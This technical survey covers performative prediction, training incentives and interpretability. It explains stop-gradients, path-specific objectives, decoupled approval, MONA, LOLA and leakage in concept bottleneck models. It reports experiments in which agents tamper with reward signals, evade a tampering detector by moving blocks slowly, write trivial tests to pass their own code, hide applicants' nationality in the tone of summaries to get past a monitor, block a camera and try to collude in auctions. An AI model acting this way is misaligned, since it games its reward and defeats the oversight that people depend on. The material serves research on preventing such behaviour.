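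When raising a forecast makes the event less likely, gradient steps can converge even where complete retraining does not. Let f(p) = 1 − p, as when a warning of heavy traffic keeps drivers at home. Complete retraining from 0.2 gives 0.8, then 0.2 again, and continues to alternate. Gradient steps of size 0.1 multiply the distance from 0.5 by 0.6 each time, so they converge to 0.5. With two outcomes, small enough steps converge from a nearby start whenever f′(p\*) is below 1, however negative it is. With more outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues prove local convergence if the influence of the forecast at p\* is smaller than the ratio of the least to the greatest curvature of the scoring rule there, which is 1 for squared error.

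These results adapt a more general theory from Perdomo and colleagues' *Performative Prediction* (2020), in which a model's parameters affect the data it later receives. Loan applicants, for example, may change their behaviour in response to the model that scores them. In the notation of *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026), retraining converges to a stable model at a steady rate if ε < α/β. Here ε is how strongly the data respond to the model, α is the minimum curvature of the loss, and β is an upper bound on how fast the loss's gradient changes. The worked example satisfies this condition, with ε = 0.5 and α/β = 1.

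The theory also bounds the distance between stable and optimal models. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, gives the bound as 2Lε/α, where L now measures how much the loss changes with the data. In the example, the bound is 0.5, and the two models, at 0.4 and 0, are 0.4 apart. *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (2021) points out that when the assumptions fail, retraining may stop very far from the optimum or never settle. Its method, performative gradient descent, instead estimates how the data respond to the model and follows the full gradient.

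Later work has extended both approaches. *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation* (2026) describes a method for finding a stable model that also tolerates errors in the observed data. At each step, the method trains the model on deliberately unfavourable variations of that data. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) sorts the available algorithms by whether they aim for stability or optimality, and notes that one drawback of retraining is that the stable point may be suboptimal and even unfair.

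Much of this literature treats the stable point as a convenient approximation to the optimum, whereas Oesterheld and colleagues try to avoid the optimum. They differ because they use the loss for different purposes. The full gradient is right for a company that wants fewer errors and doesn't mind how it gets them. But people who will base decisions on the forecast need it to be true, and the lower loss at p = 0 doesn't help them.

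### Honest forecasts that still steer events

A stop-gradient makes the forecast true, but it doesn't make the forecast harmless. Suppose a bank has three large depositors and fails if at least two of them withdraw. Each withdraws with a probability equal to the announced chance of failure. The true chance is then

f(p) = 3p² − 2p³

which has fixed points at 0, ½ and 1. All three are performatively stable in the sense defined above, but training doesn't stay near all of them. The slope of f is 0 at both ends and 1.5 in the middle, so the forecast moves away from ½ and towards 0 or 1. Complete retraining from 0.4 gives about 0.35, 0.28, 0.20 and 0.10 on the way to 0. From 0.6 it gives 0.65, 0.72, 0.80 and 0.90 on the way to 1.

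The starting forecast therefore determines whether the bank survives. If training starts at exactly ½ and learns from sampled outcomes with a step size of 0.1, the first outcome moves the forecast to 0.4 or 0.6, and the bank's survival depends largely on chance. In every case the final forecast is perfectly accurate. The forecasts cause any collapse, even though no update reinforces the collapse as a way to improve the score.

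The full gradient wouldn't help, because it points the same way as the semi-gradient everywhere in this example. Close to ½, it is also about four times as large. Since 0 and 1 both have zero loss, the score doesn't favor a solvent bank over a failed one.

Oesterheld and colleagues give a bank-run example with less extreme numbers and fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. The slopes there are 0.4, 1.225 and 0.64, so a stop-gradient forecaster that starts below 60% ends at 10%, and one that starts above 60% ends at 90%. The honest forecasts of 10% and 90% have the same expected squared error, 0.09. Announcing 100% makes the true probability 94.6% and has an expected loss of only 0.054, the lowest available. A forecaster that optimised its influence would therefore have a reason to cause the run, while a stop-gradient forecaster might or might not cause it, depending on where it starts.

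Treutlein and Hudson prefer the stop-gradient forecaster because its forecasts are honest and it doesn't select among fixed points to serve a goal. The fixed point it reaches depends on where it started and how it searches. They think it could be safe if there is only one fixed point and it is acceptable, or if there are several and most are acceptable. They think the safest forecaster would predict only things it can't influence.

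They also note that a stop-gradient forecaster may steer events just to find a fixed point, meaning a forecast that comes true once it is published. If most forecasts would defeat themselves, the search could end at a drastic one. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* describes how this might happen in an imagined machine called the Predict-O-Matic. It drafts a forecast, predicts what would happen if that forecast were published, and revises the draft to match, repeating this until the forecast and its consequences agree. It can do this without knowing that it is the Predict-O-Matic, as long as it has learned that the Predict-O-Matic's forecasts usually come true.

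Someone could choose the starting point deliberately, or decide not to publish. *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions* (Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen, 2025) argues that predictions which steer the world place new responsibilities on developers, deployers, regulators and policy-makers. The bank example supports this, since accuracy is no basis for choosing which of two accurate forecasts to bring about.

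### Learning from separate examples

So far, each forecast has affected only its own outcome. A predictor might also give an answer now that makes later questions easier to answer. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) calls a predictor myopic if it instead makes each output the best prediction it can.

In *Partial Agency*, an essay from September 2019, Abram Demski argues that ordinary supervised learning tends to produce myopia. Suppose a predictor normally has a loss of 0.20 on each of two questions. By answering the first slightly wrongly, at a loss of 0.21, it could change the world so that its loss on the second is only 0.05. The total would fall from 0.40 to 0.26. But the gradient from the first question favours the accurate answer, and the gradient from the second gives the first answer no credit for making the second question easier. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, gives earlier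 actions credit for later rewards.

Demski thinks that if the parts of a network that manipulate happened to be the same parts that benefit, the arrangement would be fragile. Other parts could learn to give the easy second answer without giving anything up to manipulate, and these "parasites" would share the reinforcement and gradually displace the parts that do manipulate.

Demski thinks this is why learning changes beliefs to fit the world rather than the world to fit beliefs. He compares it to a Nash equilibrium, in which each player takes the others' strategies as given. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A player known to go straight unusually often would make opponents swerve more, but a player trained to treat opponents' behaviour as fixed won't learn to do this. That player gives up some reward, just as the honest forecaster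 gives up some score, and Demski says this is exactly what we want for beliefs.

One commenter proposed that the effect arises because learning algorithms assume their examples are independent. Demski replied that it also appears without this assumption, in a learner that weights many hypotheses by how well each has predicted. Suppose a manipulative hypothesis has 99 times the weight of a parasitic one. On each first question, the manipulative hypothesis gives the actual outcome a probability of 0.6 and the parasitic one gives it 0.8. They do equally well on the easy second question. Each pair of questions multiplies the parasitic hypothesis's relative weight by 4/3, so it overtakes the manipulative one after 16 pairs. The manipulation stops once the manipulative hypothesis has too little weight to carry it out.

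The AI safety researcher Wei Dai objected that this covers only influence on other questions. Training might produce a model with its own goal, such as minimizing the loss value stored in the computer's memory. Such a model would answer questions well because that is usually the easiest way to lower the value. But if it became capable enough, it might change the world to fit its answer by outputting text that exploits a software flaw and overwrites the stored loss or correct answer.

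Evan Hubinger, whose work on myopia had prompted the essay, replied that this would be very surprising. He expects learned goals to be simple and easy to state in terms of the model's inputs. Animals, for instance, evolved an aversion to pain rather than a desire to spread their DNA, which would have required a complicated understanding of the world. A goal about a memory location seems similarly complicated. Wei Dai answered that with varied enough data and enough further training, a model that cared about the recorded loss would do better than one with a simpler substitute goal, so training should eventually favour it. Another commenter described a different route, in which a model starts out wanting accurate answers, notices that these always match what the memory contains, and comes to want to match the memory instead.

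Demski leaned towards Hubinger's view of what was likely but accepted Wei Dai's point that myopia doesn't guarantee learning "in one direction". The essay already included the caveat that it was not a direct argument against models with goals of their own. A single goal-directed part of a network could receive all the reinforcement for a manipulation, leaving none for parasites. Demski later limited the claim to cases where "the rules of the game remain intact", which excludes a model that rewrites its own loss.

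Hubinger's reply seems weaker for current language models than it did in 2019. Their training data includes a lot of text about computers and how training works, so they no longer have to build that understanding from nothing to have a goal that refers to a recorded loss. Wei Dai's objection needs a reason why training would produce that goal rather than a desire for accurate answers. If the record is correct and the model can't tamper with it, both goals lead to the same outputs, so the gradient doesn't favour either. Mistakes in the recorded answers would favour the wrong goal, because a model that predicts the record would reproduce the mistakes and get a lower loss. A stop-gradient on the outcome doesn't change this, because the mistaken answer is the target with or without it.

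## Can training ignore an agent's influence on people, on its reward and on other learners?

An agent that learns from rewards gets credit for how its actions change the world. If a recommender gets a higher reward by making readers easier to please, or a robot does so by breaking the sensor that measures its reward, training reinforces those actions. As with the forecaster, no derivative passes through the world, so a stop-gradient has nothing to block, but here a score-function gradient reinforces the actions anyway. Developers who want training to ignore some kind of influence have to change the reward or the rule for assigning credit to actions.

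### Tracing an incentive in a diagram

A causal influence diagram helps show which influence matters. It has a node for each action, reward and other relevant variable, and an arrow from each node to the ones it directly affects. For a news recommender, one path runs from the choice of article to later clicks through the reader's tastes, and another runs through whether the reader comes back.

An agent has an instrumental control incentive over a variable if influencing that variable is a way for it to earn more reward. To test for one, we can take a policy that maximizes expected reward, keep its action the same, and give the variable the value it would have had after a different action. If the expected reward changes, the policy was relying on its influence over that variable. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) uses a graphical criterion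 from earlier work by Everitt and others, under which such an incentive is possible exactly when a chain of arrows in the causal diagram leads from the action through the variable to the reward. The chain doesn't guarantee an incentive, because the effect along it may be too weak to matter.

An agent can also change a variable that it has no incentive to change. In an example from *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024), Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. Bob would have no reason to start the fire if the insurer were going to pay anyway, but he would still start it if the car were going to burn anyway. Ward and colleagues therefore count the payment as intended and the loss of the car as a side effect. They prove that the graphical criterion for intended effects is the same as the one for control incentives.

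The criterion doesn't distinguish honest influence from manipulation. An agent that behaves well to earn a good report has an incentive to influence the report, and so does an agent that falsifies it. *The Veto Variable* (2026) suggests cutting the path from the agent's conduct to the report, then checking whether the agent would still gain by influencing the report. If it would, it has an incentive to manipulate.

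### Scoring actions against an unchanged reader

Farquhar and colleagues also cut a path, but in the training objective. They call a variable delicate if it is hard to write a good reward for and easy to manipulate, as a person's political beliefs may be. Let Z_a be the delicate variable's value after action a, and let R(a, z) be the total reward for action a if the variable has value z. The designer chooses a default action ā and a policy for all later actions.

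- Ordinary objective: the average of R(a, Z_a)
- Path-specific objective: the average of R(a, Z_ā)

The agent's action still affects the reward by every other route, but the delicate variable takes the value it would have had under the default action. A stop-gradient around Z_a would not achieve this, because the reward would still contain the value changed by the agent's action.

Suppose a reader clicks on a science article 60% of the time and on a political rant 50% of the time. Seeing a rant today raises the chance that they click on another rant tomorrow to 90%. Tomorrow the recommender will show whichever article the reader is more likely to click on. The default action is to show science today, which doesn't change the reader's tastes.

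| Shown today | Clicks today | Clicks tomorrow | Ordinary total | Clicks tomorrow, tastes unchanged | Path-specific total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Rant | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 1.1 |

The ordinary objective favours the rant, which loses 0.1 clicks today but gains 0.3 tomorrow. The path-specific objective favours science. Unlike a discount factor of zero, it can still count future clicks from readers who come back because they liked an article, since it excludes only the effects that come from changing the reader's tastes.

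An agent trained this way still responds to delicate variables that change for other reasons. Farquhar and colleagues show this in a small simulated world where an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path gives a reward of 1 and a short path gives 10, but a person stands on the short path, and the agent can push them into the river. Ordinary training teaches the agent to push the person and collect 10. When the person's position is treated as the delicate variable and fixed at "on the path", the agent takes the long path and gets 1. If the person ends up in the river by accident, the agent takes the short path.

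Farquhar and colleagues then used a simulated news site built by Krueger and colleagues, with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users who click become more likely to return, and all users grow more interested in the topics they see. An outer loop regularly replaces the worst recommenders with copies of the best, which favours those that make their users more predictable. Farquhar and colleagues treated the users' interests as delicate, but not their loyalty, and changed the outer loop's scores to be computed as if the recommender had not influenced those interests.

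This slowed the change in users' interests without much loss of accuracy, and it had no noticeable effect on loyalty. Training took less than 15% longer. Three estimates of what the interests would otherwise have been worked about equally well: their initial values, a simple rule for how they drift, and a simulation of the effect of a recommender that chooses at random. The simulation did slightly better than the other two.

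The users' interests still changed. Even a recommender that chose at random shifted them somewhat, because these users come to like whatever they see. An accurate recommender shifts them faster because it shows people the same topics more often. The same can happen in the two-article example. If the reader already clicks on rants 65% of the time, the recommender will show a rant tomorrow even if tastes don't change. The path-specific total is then 1.3 for a rant today and 1.25 for science. The recommender shows the rant only because it gets more clicks today, but the reader's tastes change as a side effect. Removing the incentive is therefore enough only when the delicate variable is also stable, which Farquhar and colleagues define as meaning that unintended influence on it rarely does harm. They say stability seems hard to prove.

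The method also needs a causal model of how the agent's actions affect people. For effects more than one step ahead, experiments alone can't supply the necessary quantities, because they would need a reader whose later behaviour reflects today's article in one respect, such as loyalty, and a different article in another, such as taste. No such reader exists. A simulator can compute the result, but its accuracy depends on the simulator's. Designers must also measure things like beliefs and decide which of them count as delicate. Farquhar and colleagues describe that decision as a complicated ethical choice.

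### Rating an action the agent did not take

Sometimes the delicate variable is the feedback itself. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020) considers agents that can interfere with every channel through which people rate them. Its method starts with approval, a rating of how desirable an action is overall. The rating includes the action's long-term effects, so the agent only has to choose the action with the highest rating. But training will still reinforce an action that raises its own rating by corrupting the feedback.

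Decoupled approval avoids this by drawing two actions independently from the agent's policy. The agent carries out one of them, a, while the supervisor rates the other, k. The update is

θ ← θ + α·d·∇log π(k | s)

where d is the rating that reaches the agent, including the effect of any tampering. The update changes only how likely the agent is to choose the rated action.

Suppose useful work deserves a rating of 1 and tampering deserves 0, but tampering adds 10 to the next rating. If the agent is always rated on the action it takes, work gets 1 and tampering gets 10. With decoupling, an agent that tampers half the time inflates half the ratings of each action. Work then averages 6 and tampering averages 5, so training favours work.

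The general proof relies on the same fact as the baselines in language-model training. The inflation doesn't depend on which action the supervisor rated, so its product with ∇log π(k | s) averages to zero. The average update is therefore the same as with untampered ratings.

The proof assumes that tampering shifts all ratings equally, which Uesato and colleagues consider too strong for many real settings. An agent might, for instance, persuade its supervisor that persuasion is good. If tampering adds 10 only to ratings of tampering, and the agent tampers half the time, those ratings average 5, compared with 1 for work, so training reinforces tampering. If the agent tampers 5% of the time, they average 0.5, and training still discourages it. Uesato and colleagues similarly suspect that the method can work without the assumption if tampering is rare enough.

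They tested it in a simulated 3D world where agents collect apples. The world stores each rating as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push or throw. They counted an episode as tampering if the rating the agent received ever differed from the true one by more than 10.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
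| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning on secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% was probably accidental. Decoupled approval with a policy gradient matched that rate. But much of the improvement came from approval alone. Agents trained on approval without decoupling tampered when they came across a block on their way to the apples, but they didn't go looking for one.

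The detector failed because the agent learned to evade it by moving each block a little at a time. In 46% of episodes, the agent tampered without setting off the detector. Decoupled approval doesn't depend on anyone recognising tampering, but it needs accurate ratings, which in this experiment came from a network trained on the true rewards. A human supervisor would have to judge actions that the agent never carried out, which may be harder than judging visible results.

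### Giving a step no credit for later reward

Looking ahead also gives an agent a reason to build influence over people. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models an adviser that can increase its influence over someone, measured from 0 to 1, by accepting a small penalty. More patient advisers build more influence. The adviser stops at 1/3 when its discount factor is 0.6, at 8/9 when it is 0.9 and at about 0.99 when it is 0.99. Without the penalty, the adviser's patience makes no difference.

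Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a training method that removes this kind of foresight and replaces it with an overseer's judgement. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. In each state s, the two kinds of training favour the action a that maximises

- Ordinary reinforcement learning: r(s, a) + expected later reward
- MONA: r(s, a) + approval(s, a)

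The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects, made without seeing what follows. The agent can therefore learn long plans, but only if each step looks good to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues use influence diagrams to prove that a MONA agent has no control incentive over later states and rewards. It does have a control incentive over its current approval, so it may still learn to mislead the overseer within a single step.

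The method targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent uses one step to set up an undeserved reward in a later one. Farquhar and colleagues tested it in three settings, two of them with the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash.

In the first setting, the model writes ten tests for a programming problem and then writes code to pass them. A grader scores the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they cover. Ordinary training led the model to write trivial tests. For a list-sorting problem, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA earned less reward during training but did better on separate tests that it hadn't written.

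For example, suppose the score for the tests has a tenth of the weight of the score for the code. Thorough tests earn 0.09 and lead to code that passes 60% of them, while trivial tests earn 0.08 and lead to code that passes them all. The totals are 0.69 and 1.08, so ordinary training favours trivial tests. MONA trains the first step using only the test scores, 0.09 and 0.08, so it favours thorough tests.

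In the podcast interview *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Filan (2025) asked Lindner, one of MONA's developers, what happens if trivial and thorough tests score equally well. Lindner replied that nothing would then push the model towards trivial tests or away from them. He thinks the grader in the experiment probably also preferred thorough tests, though its instructions mentioned only correctness. If so, MONA's success here was partly due to the grader's unplanned preference.

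In the second setting, the model summarises a loan application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, and then accepts or rejects the application based on the summary. A monitor penalises any mention of nationality. In the made-up data, the correct decision matches the applicant's nationality every time and their cash flow 70% of the time. The reward is 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, so a model that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

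Ordinary training went well beyond 0.4, and the monitor detected almost nothing. The model had learned to convey nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more sceptically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers switched the nationalities and changed nothing else, the model's score fell sharply. Under MONA, summaries get no credit for the decisions that follow. In a blog post about the work, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah report that the MONA model reached about the 70% that is possible without nationality.

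In the third setting, an agent in a 4×4 grid is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both in for twice the reward. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) analysed the data that MONA's developers had released from this setting. Heath also tried replacing the exact approval, which came from a policy known to behave well, with approval from classifiers trained on examples.

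| Training | Blocks the camera and scores twice | Behaves as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The last row is weak evidence about safety, since an agent that mostly fails has few chances to cheat. Heath used at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and ran most settings only once. Longer training might improve the agent's behaviour or bring the cheating back.

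MONA can fail if the approval depends on real outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues tried rating each loan summary by passing it to a frozen copy of the model and checking the resulting decision. The model in training again learned to put nationality into the tone of its summaries, because the frozen copy could already pick it up without further training. Rewarding each step for the final result of the whole task would recreate ordinary reinforcement learning.

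Not learning from outcomes also lowers performance. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would probably not have learned that move, because no overseer would have approved of it in advance. The loss is limited if an expert can accurately estimate how well they themselves could continue after each action, because an agent that maximises reward plus this estimate does at least as well as the expert. Farquhar and colleagues intended MONA for much more capable systems and didn't recommend it for those of early 2025, whose mistakes they thought developers could still detect and fix.

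MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within one step. In the programming task, the model sometimes wrote code that listed the expected answer to each test, and the developers discouraged this with a length penalty. Filan also raises the researcher Richard Ngo's objection that an overseer can misjudge an imagined future as easily as a real one. Someone who rates the first paragraph of a book might picture a bestseller without realising that the book will be propaganda. Their approval would then reinforce the first step of a harmful plan, even though the agent never gets credit for later steps.

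A model may also have goals of its own that favour such plans. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah note that the model could take a single action that commits it to pursuing those goals later. MONA doesn't reward this, but it doesn't prevent it.

### Learners that change other learners

Another agent in the environment may be learning too, and ordinary training treats its strategy as fixed during each update. Let two players have parameters θ₁ and θ₂ and average payoffs V₁ and V₂. A naive player 1 follows the derivative of V₁ in θ₁ and holds θ₂ constant. LOLA, short for learning with opponent-learning awareness, is a method that Foerster and colleagues published in 2018. It has player 1 anticipate that player 2 will take a gradient step as well, and maximise

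V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + η·∇V₂)

where ∇V₂ is player 2's own gradient and η the size of its step. Player 2's gradient depends on θ₁, so player 1 can influence what player 2 learns. LOLA differentiates through this dependence. A stop-gradient around the second argument would give a player that foresees the other's next move but ignores its own effect on it.

The prisoner's dilemma shows the difference. In each round, cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 3. Both do better if both cooperate, but each does better in any single round by refusing. Let player 2 cooperate with probability q, and let player 1 answer each cooperative move with cooperation in the next round with probability r and otherwise refuse. The average payoffs are then

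V₁ = 3q − rq

V₂ = 3rq − q

With r and q both at 0.5 and η = 0.1, player 2's derivative is 3r − 1 = 0.5, so its next step will raise q to 0.55. Player 1's derivative in r depends on what it holds constant:

- Current q held constant: −0.5
- Foreseen q held constant: −0.55
- Nothing held constant: 0.20

The naive player learns to return fewer favours. Once r is below 1/3, player 2 loses more by cooperating than it gains, so it learns to stop, and both players end up with nothing. The LOLA player returns more favours, because doing so teaches player 2 to cooperate. In Foerster and colleagues' experiments on the repeated dilemma, pairs of LOLA agents mostly learned tit-for-tat (copying the other player's last move), while naive learners mostly refused to cooperate.

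A player can also shape the other's learning to exploit them. If player 1 uses LOLA and player 2 keeps learning naively, this example settles at r = 1/3 and q = 0.8. Player 1 returns just enough favours to keep player 2 cooperating. Player 1 earns about 2.13 per round, more than the 2 each would get from full cooperation, and player 2 earns nothing.

An agent can shape another player's learning without differentiating through it. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) introduces ShapeLLM, which adapts this idea to language models. The models play many rounds of a simple game, grouped into episodes, and the opponent's weights change between episodes. The shaper's prompt includes a running summary of both players' past moves, from which the shaper can infer how the opponent is changing. Rewards from later episodes can reinforce earlier moves that changed the opponent's strategy. This incentive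 again comes through the score-function term, so a stop-gradient on the opponent's update would not remove it.

Training may not teach an agent to influence another learner, even when the agent has an incentive to do so. MONA's developers also had two language-model agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. Each agent had a price limit for each auction, and the winner's reward was its limit minus the price it paid. Each had the higher limit in exactly half the auctions, so they could both have profited by taking turns to win for a penny.

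With MONA, which here gave no credit beyond a single auction, the agents learned to bid up to their limits. Farquhar and colleagues expected ordinary training over the whole series of auctions to produce collusion. The agents did try schemes for colluding, including one in which an agent revealed a high limit by opening at 0.0001 and a low one by opening at 0.01. The agents' rewards rose when they cooperated, but they never settled on a scheme and went back to bidding up to their limits. Farquhar and colleagues suspect this happened because both agents were changing at once during training and the episodes were much longer than in their other experiments.

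## Can blocked gradients keep a model's internal signals and written reasoning informative?

Developers who can't remove every incentive to misbehave can still try to detect misbehaviour, often by looking beyond a model's final answers. Some models, before answering, predict concepts that people can check, and others write out their reasoning. Researchers can also examine a model's activations directly. Training adjusts the weights that produce all of these signals, so it can change what the signals mean. Blocking a gradient is one way to try to prevent that.

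### Named concepts that carry something extra

A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of named concepts and then computes its answer from those predictions alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes one that grades arthritis in knee X-rays. Its first part, g, turns an X-ray into scores for ten concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. Its second part, f, turns the scores into a grade. A radiologist who disagrees with the bone-spur score can change it and see how the grade changes, but this helps only if the score actually measures bone spurs.

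Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train the two parts:

- Independent: g learns to predict the concept labels, and f learns to predict the answer from the true labels.
- Sequential: g learns first, in the same way, and f then learns from g's scores.
- Joint: both learn together from the loss λ·(concept loss) + (answer loss).

In joint training, the gradient of the answer loss flows through f into g. Putting a stop-gradient on the scores, as in f(sg(g(x))), blocks this gradient. f and g are then each trained on the same loss as in sequential training, but they can be trained at the same time.

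The table gives the errors on the X-rays and on a second task, identifying 200 bird species from 112 attributes such as wing colour. The X-ray figures are root-mean-square errors.

| Training | X-ray grade | X-ray concepts | Bird species | Bird concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
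| Ordinary network | 0.441 | | 17.5% | |

Blocking the answer's gradient didn't increase the error on the X-rays, but it added more than four points to the error on birds. Koh and colleagues point out that the joint model can modify its concepts to improve its answers. Even so, its bird concepts were slightly more accurate than those of the other two models, so we can't tell from concept accuracy alone whether a score has taken on a second meaning.

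Researchers call this second meaning "leakage". Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues give an example in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025). A model recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts records. Joint training might give high-grade tumours a score of 0.8 when the cancer seems not to have spread and 0.95 when it seems to have. Both scores round to "high grade", so the concept is still accurate, but f can use the difference. A doctor who corrects the grade would unknowingly also change the model's information about the spread.

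The pressure is easy to calculate when everything is a single number. Let the concept label be c and the right answer c + m, where m is visible in the input but missing from the label. If f simply passes on the concept score ĉ, the joint loss is

λ(ĉ − c)² + (ĉ − c − m)²

which is lowest at ĉ = c + m/(1 + λ). With λ = 1, half of m ends up in the concept score, and with λ = 0.01, 99% of it does. With a stop-gradient on the score, ĉ settles at c.

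Parisini and colleagues saw the same trend in a network with two yes-or-no concepts, where the answer was yes if either concept was present. At λ = 1, the score for the first concept already varied with the second concept and with the answer. At λ = 0.01, the scores were distributed more like the answer than like the concept they were named after.

To measure this, they compare how much a concept's score reveals about the answer y with how much the true concept reveals. *CBM-Bench* (2026), a recent benchmark, uses the same measure:

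CTL = max(0, I(ĉ, y)/H(y) − I(c, y)/H(y))

Here H(y) is the uncertainty about the answer, and I is how much of it the score or the concept removes. If the two concepts in the example are independent and each is present half the time, the first one removes 38% of the uncertainty. A score that had become a copy of the answer would remove all of it, giving a CTL of 0.62.

### Leakage without a gradient from the answer

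A stop-gradient removes the incentive to put extra information into the scores, but the scores may still contain some. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) attributes this leakage to soft scores, which are probabilities instead of yes-or-no values. It reports that researchers first demonstrated leakage under joint training and later under sequential training.

A concept predictor g that has never received a gradient from the answer might give large bone spurs a probability of 0.95 and small ones 0.7, because large ones are easier to see. Both are labeled "present". If large spurs tend to occur with worse arthritis, the answer predictor f can learn to infer a spur's size from g's confidence. In independent training, f can't learn this because it trains on the yes-or-no labels as inputs.

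Joint training still tends to leak more than sequential training. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) explains that joint training lets the answer predictor shape the concept probabilities, so they no longer reflect the concept predictor's confidence. After sequential training, a concept score of 0.7 at least reflects that predictor's own uncertainty.

Rounding the scores to yes or no before they reach f removes the information in the confidence. Parisini and colleagues treat models that combine rounding with independent training as free of leakage by definition. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes rounding as an ad hoc limit on information. Rounding also discards uncertainty that f could legitimately use, such as the difference between a clear bone spur and a doubtful one.

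Recent measurements show that leakage depends on a model's design as well as its training. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports an average leakage score (CTL) of 0.052 for a standard concept bottleneck model, 0.098 for one that represents each concept with vectors, and 0.108 for a probabilistic design called ProbCBM, each from a single run. A fourth design, ECBM, scored 0.002 because it predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts, so a low score doesn't show that the concepts explain the answer.

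*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage more directly by shuffling the concept labels among the training images and retraining the model. The shuffled labels contain no information about the image or the answer, so any accuracy above chance must come from leakage. One existing design, LF-CBM, leaked strongly in this test because its final part extracts the class from continuous concept scores.

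Leakage can be hard to spot without such tests because it doesn't necessarily make a model's answers worse. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young", which helps it classify a person as male. The paper suggests taking the concepts that should matter least and comparing how well their predicted values and their true values predict the answer.

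Some designs also give f a second route to the input that bypasses the concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) treats this route as another source of leakage. Blocking the gradient into the concept scores does not remove that route.

### Probes as readouts and as rewards

Most language models have no layer of named concepts. Researchers can instead train a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's activations and estimates, for instance, whether the model has just written something false. If h is the activations and p the probe, there are three ways to use it:

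- As a readout: the probe trains on p(sg(h)), so its loss changes the probe but not the model.
- As a reward: reinforcement learning makes outputs with good probe scores more likely, and treats each score as a constant.
- Inside the loss: training differentiates through p(h), and so changes the activations themselves.

The third option resembles joint training of a concept model. Let b be how much a model makes things up, and k how strongly its activations register this, so that a probe reads k·b. Both start at 1. Training subtracts 1 for each unit of b from the loss, because confident inventions please a grader, and adds twice the probe's reading:

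loss = 2kb − b

The derivative is 2k − 1 with respect to b and 2b with respect to k. With steps of 0.1, b falls to about 0.82 after three steps, but k falls faster. Once k is below 0.5, the penalty no longer outweighs the grader's approval, and b rises again. After six steps, b is back at 0.94 and k is about zero, so the probe detects nothing. If the update holds k constant at 1, as it can when the reading is a reward, b falls by 0.1 at each step and reaches 0.4 after six steps.

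In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, tried the second option. They wanted Gemma-3-12B-IT to hallucinate less, or state fewer false claims as fact. Gemini 2.5 Pro checked claims with web searches, and the researchers trained probes to predict its verdicts from Gemma's activations. Two probes found doubtful claims, Gemma wrote a correction or retraction, and two more probes graded it. The reward was the probe's grade multiplied by ratings of how legible and relevant the text was.

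The reward probes use the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the text. Goodfire's blog post about the work, *Features as Rewards*, says that the gradient therefore can't flow through the probes. Reinforcement learning would treat the score as a constant even without the frozen copy, but updates made for other reasons could still change the model's activations and therefore the score, much as a self-distillation teacher can drift when it shares weights with the student. With the frozen copy, only the text can change the score.

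The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%. Of this, 10 points came from the trained model making fewer false claims, 35 from the effect of inserted corrections on what the model wrote next, and 13 from the corrections themselves. The untrained model with the same monitoring and inserted corrections already achieved a reduction of about 31%, so training accounted for only part of the improvement. Computing rewards with the probes cost about $3,800 for the first 300 training steps, compared with an estimated $344,000 for having Gemini check everything.

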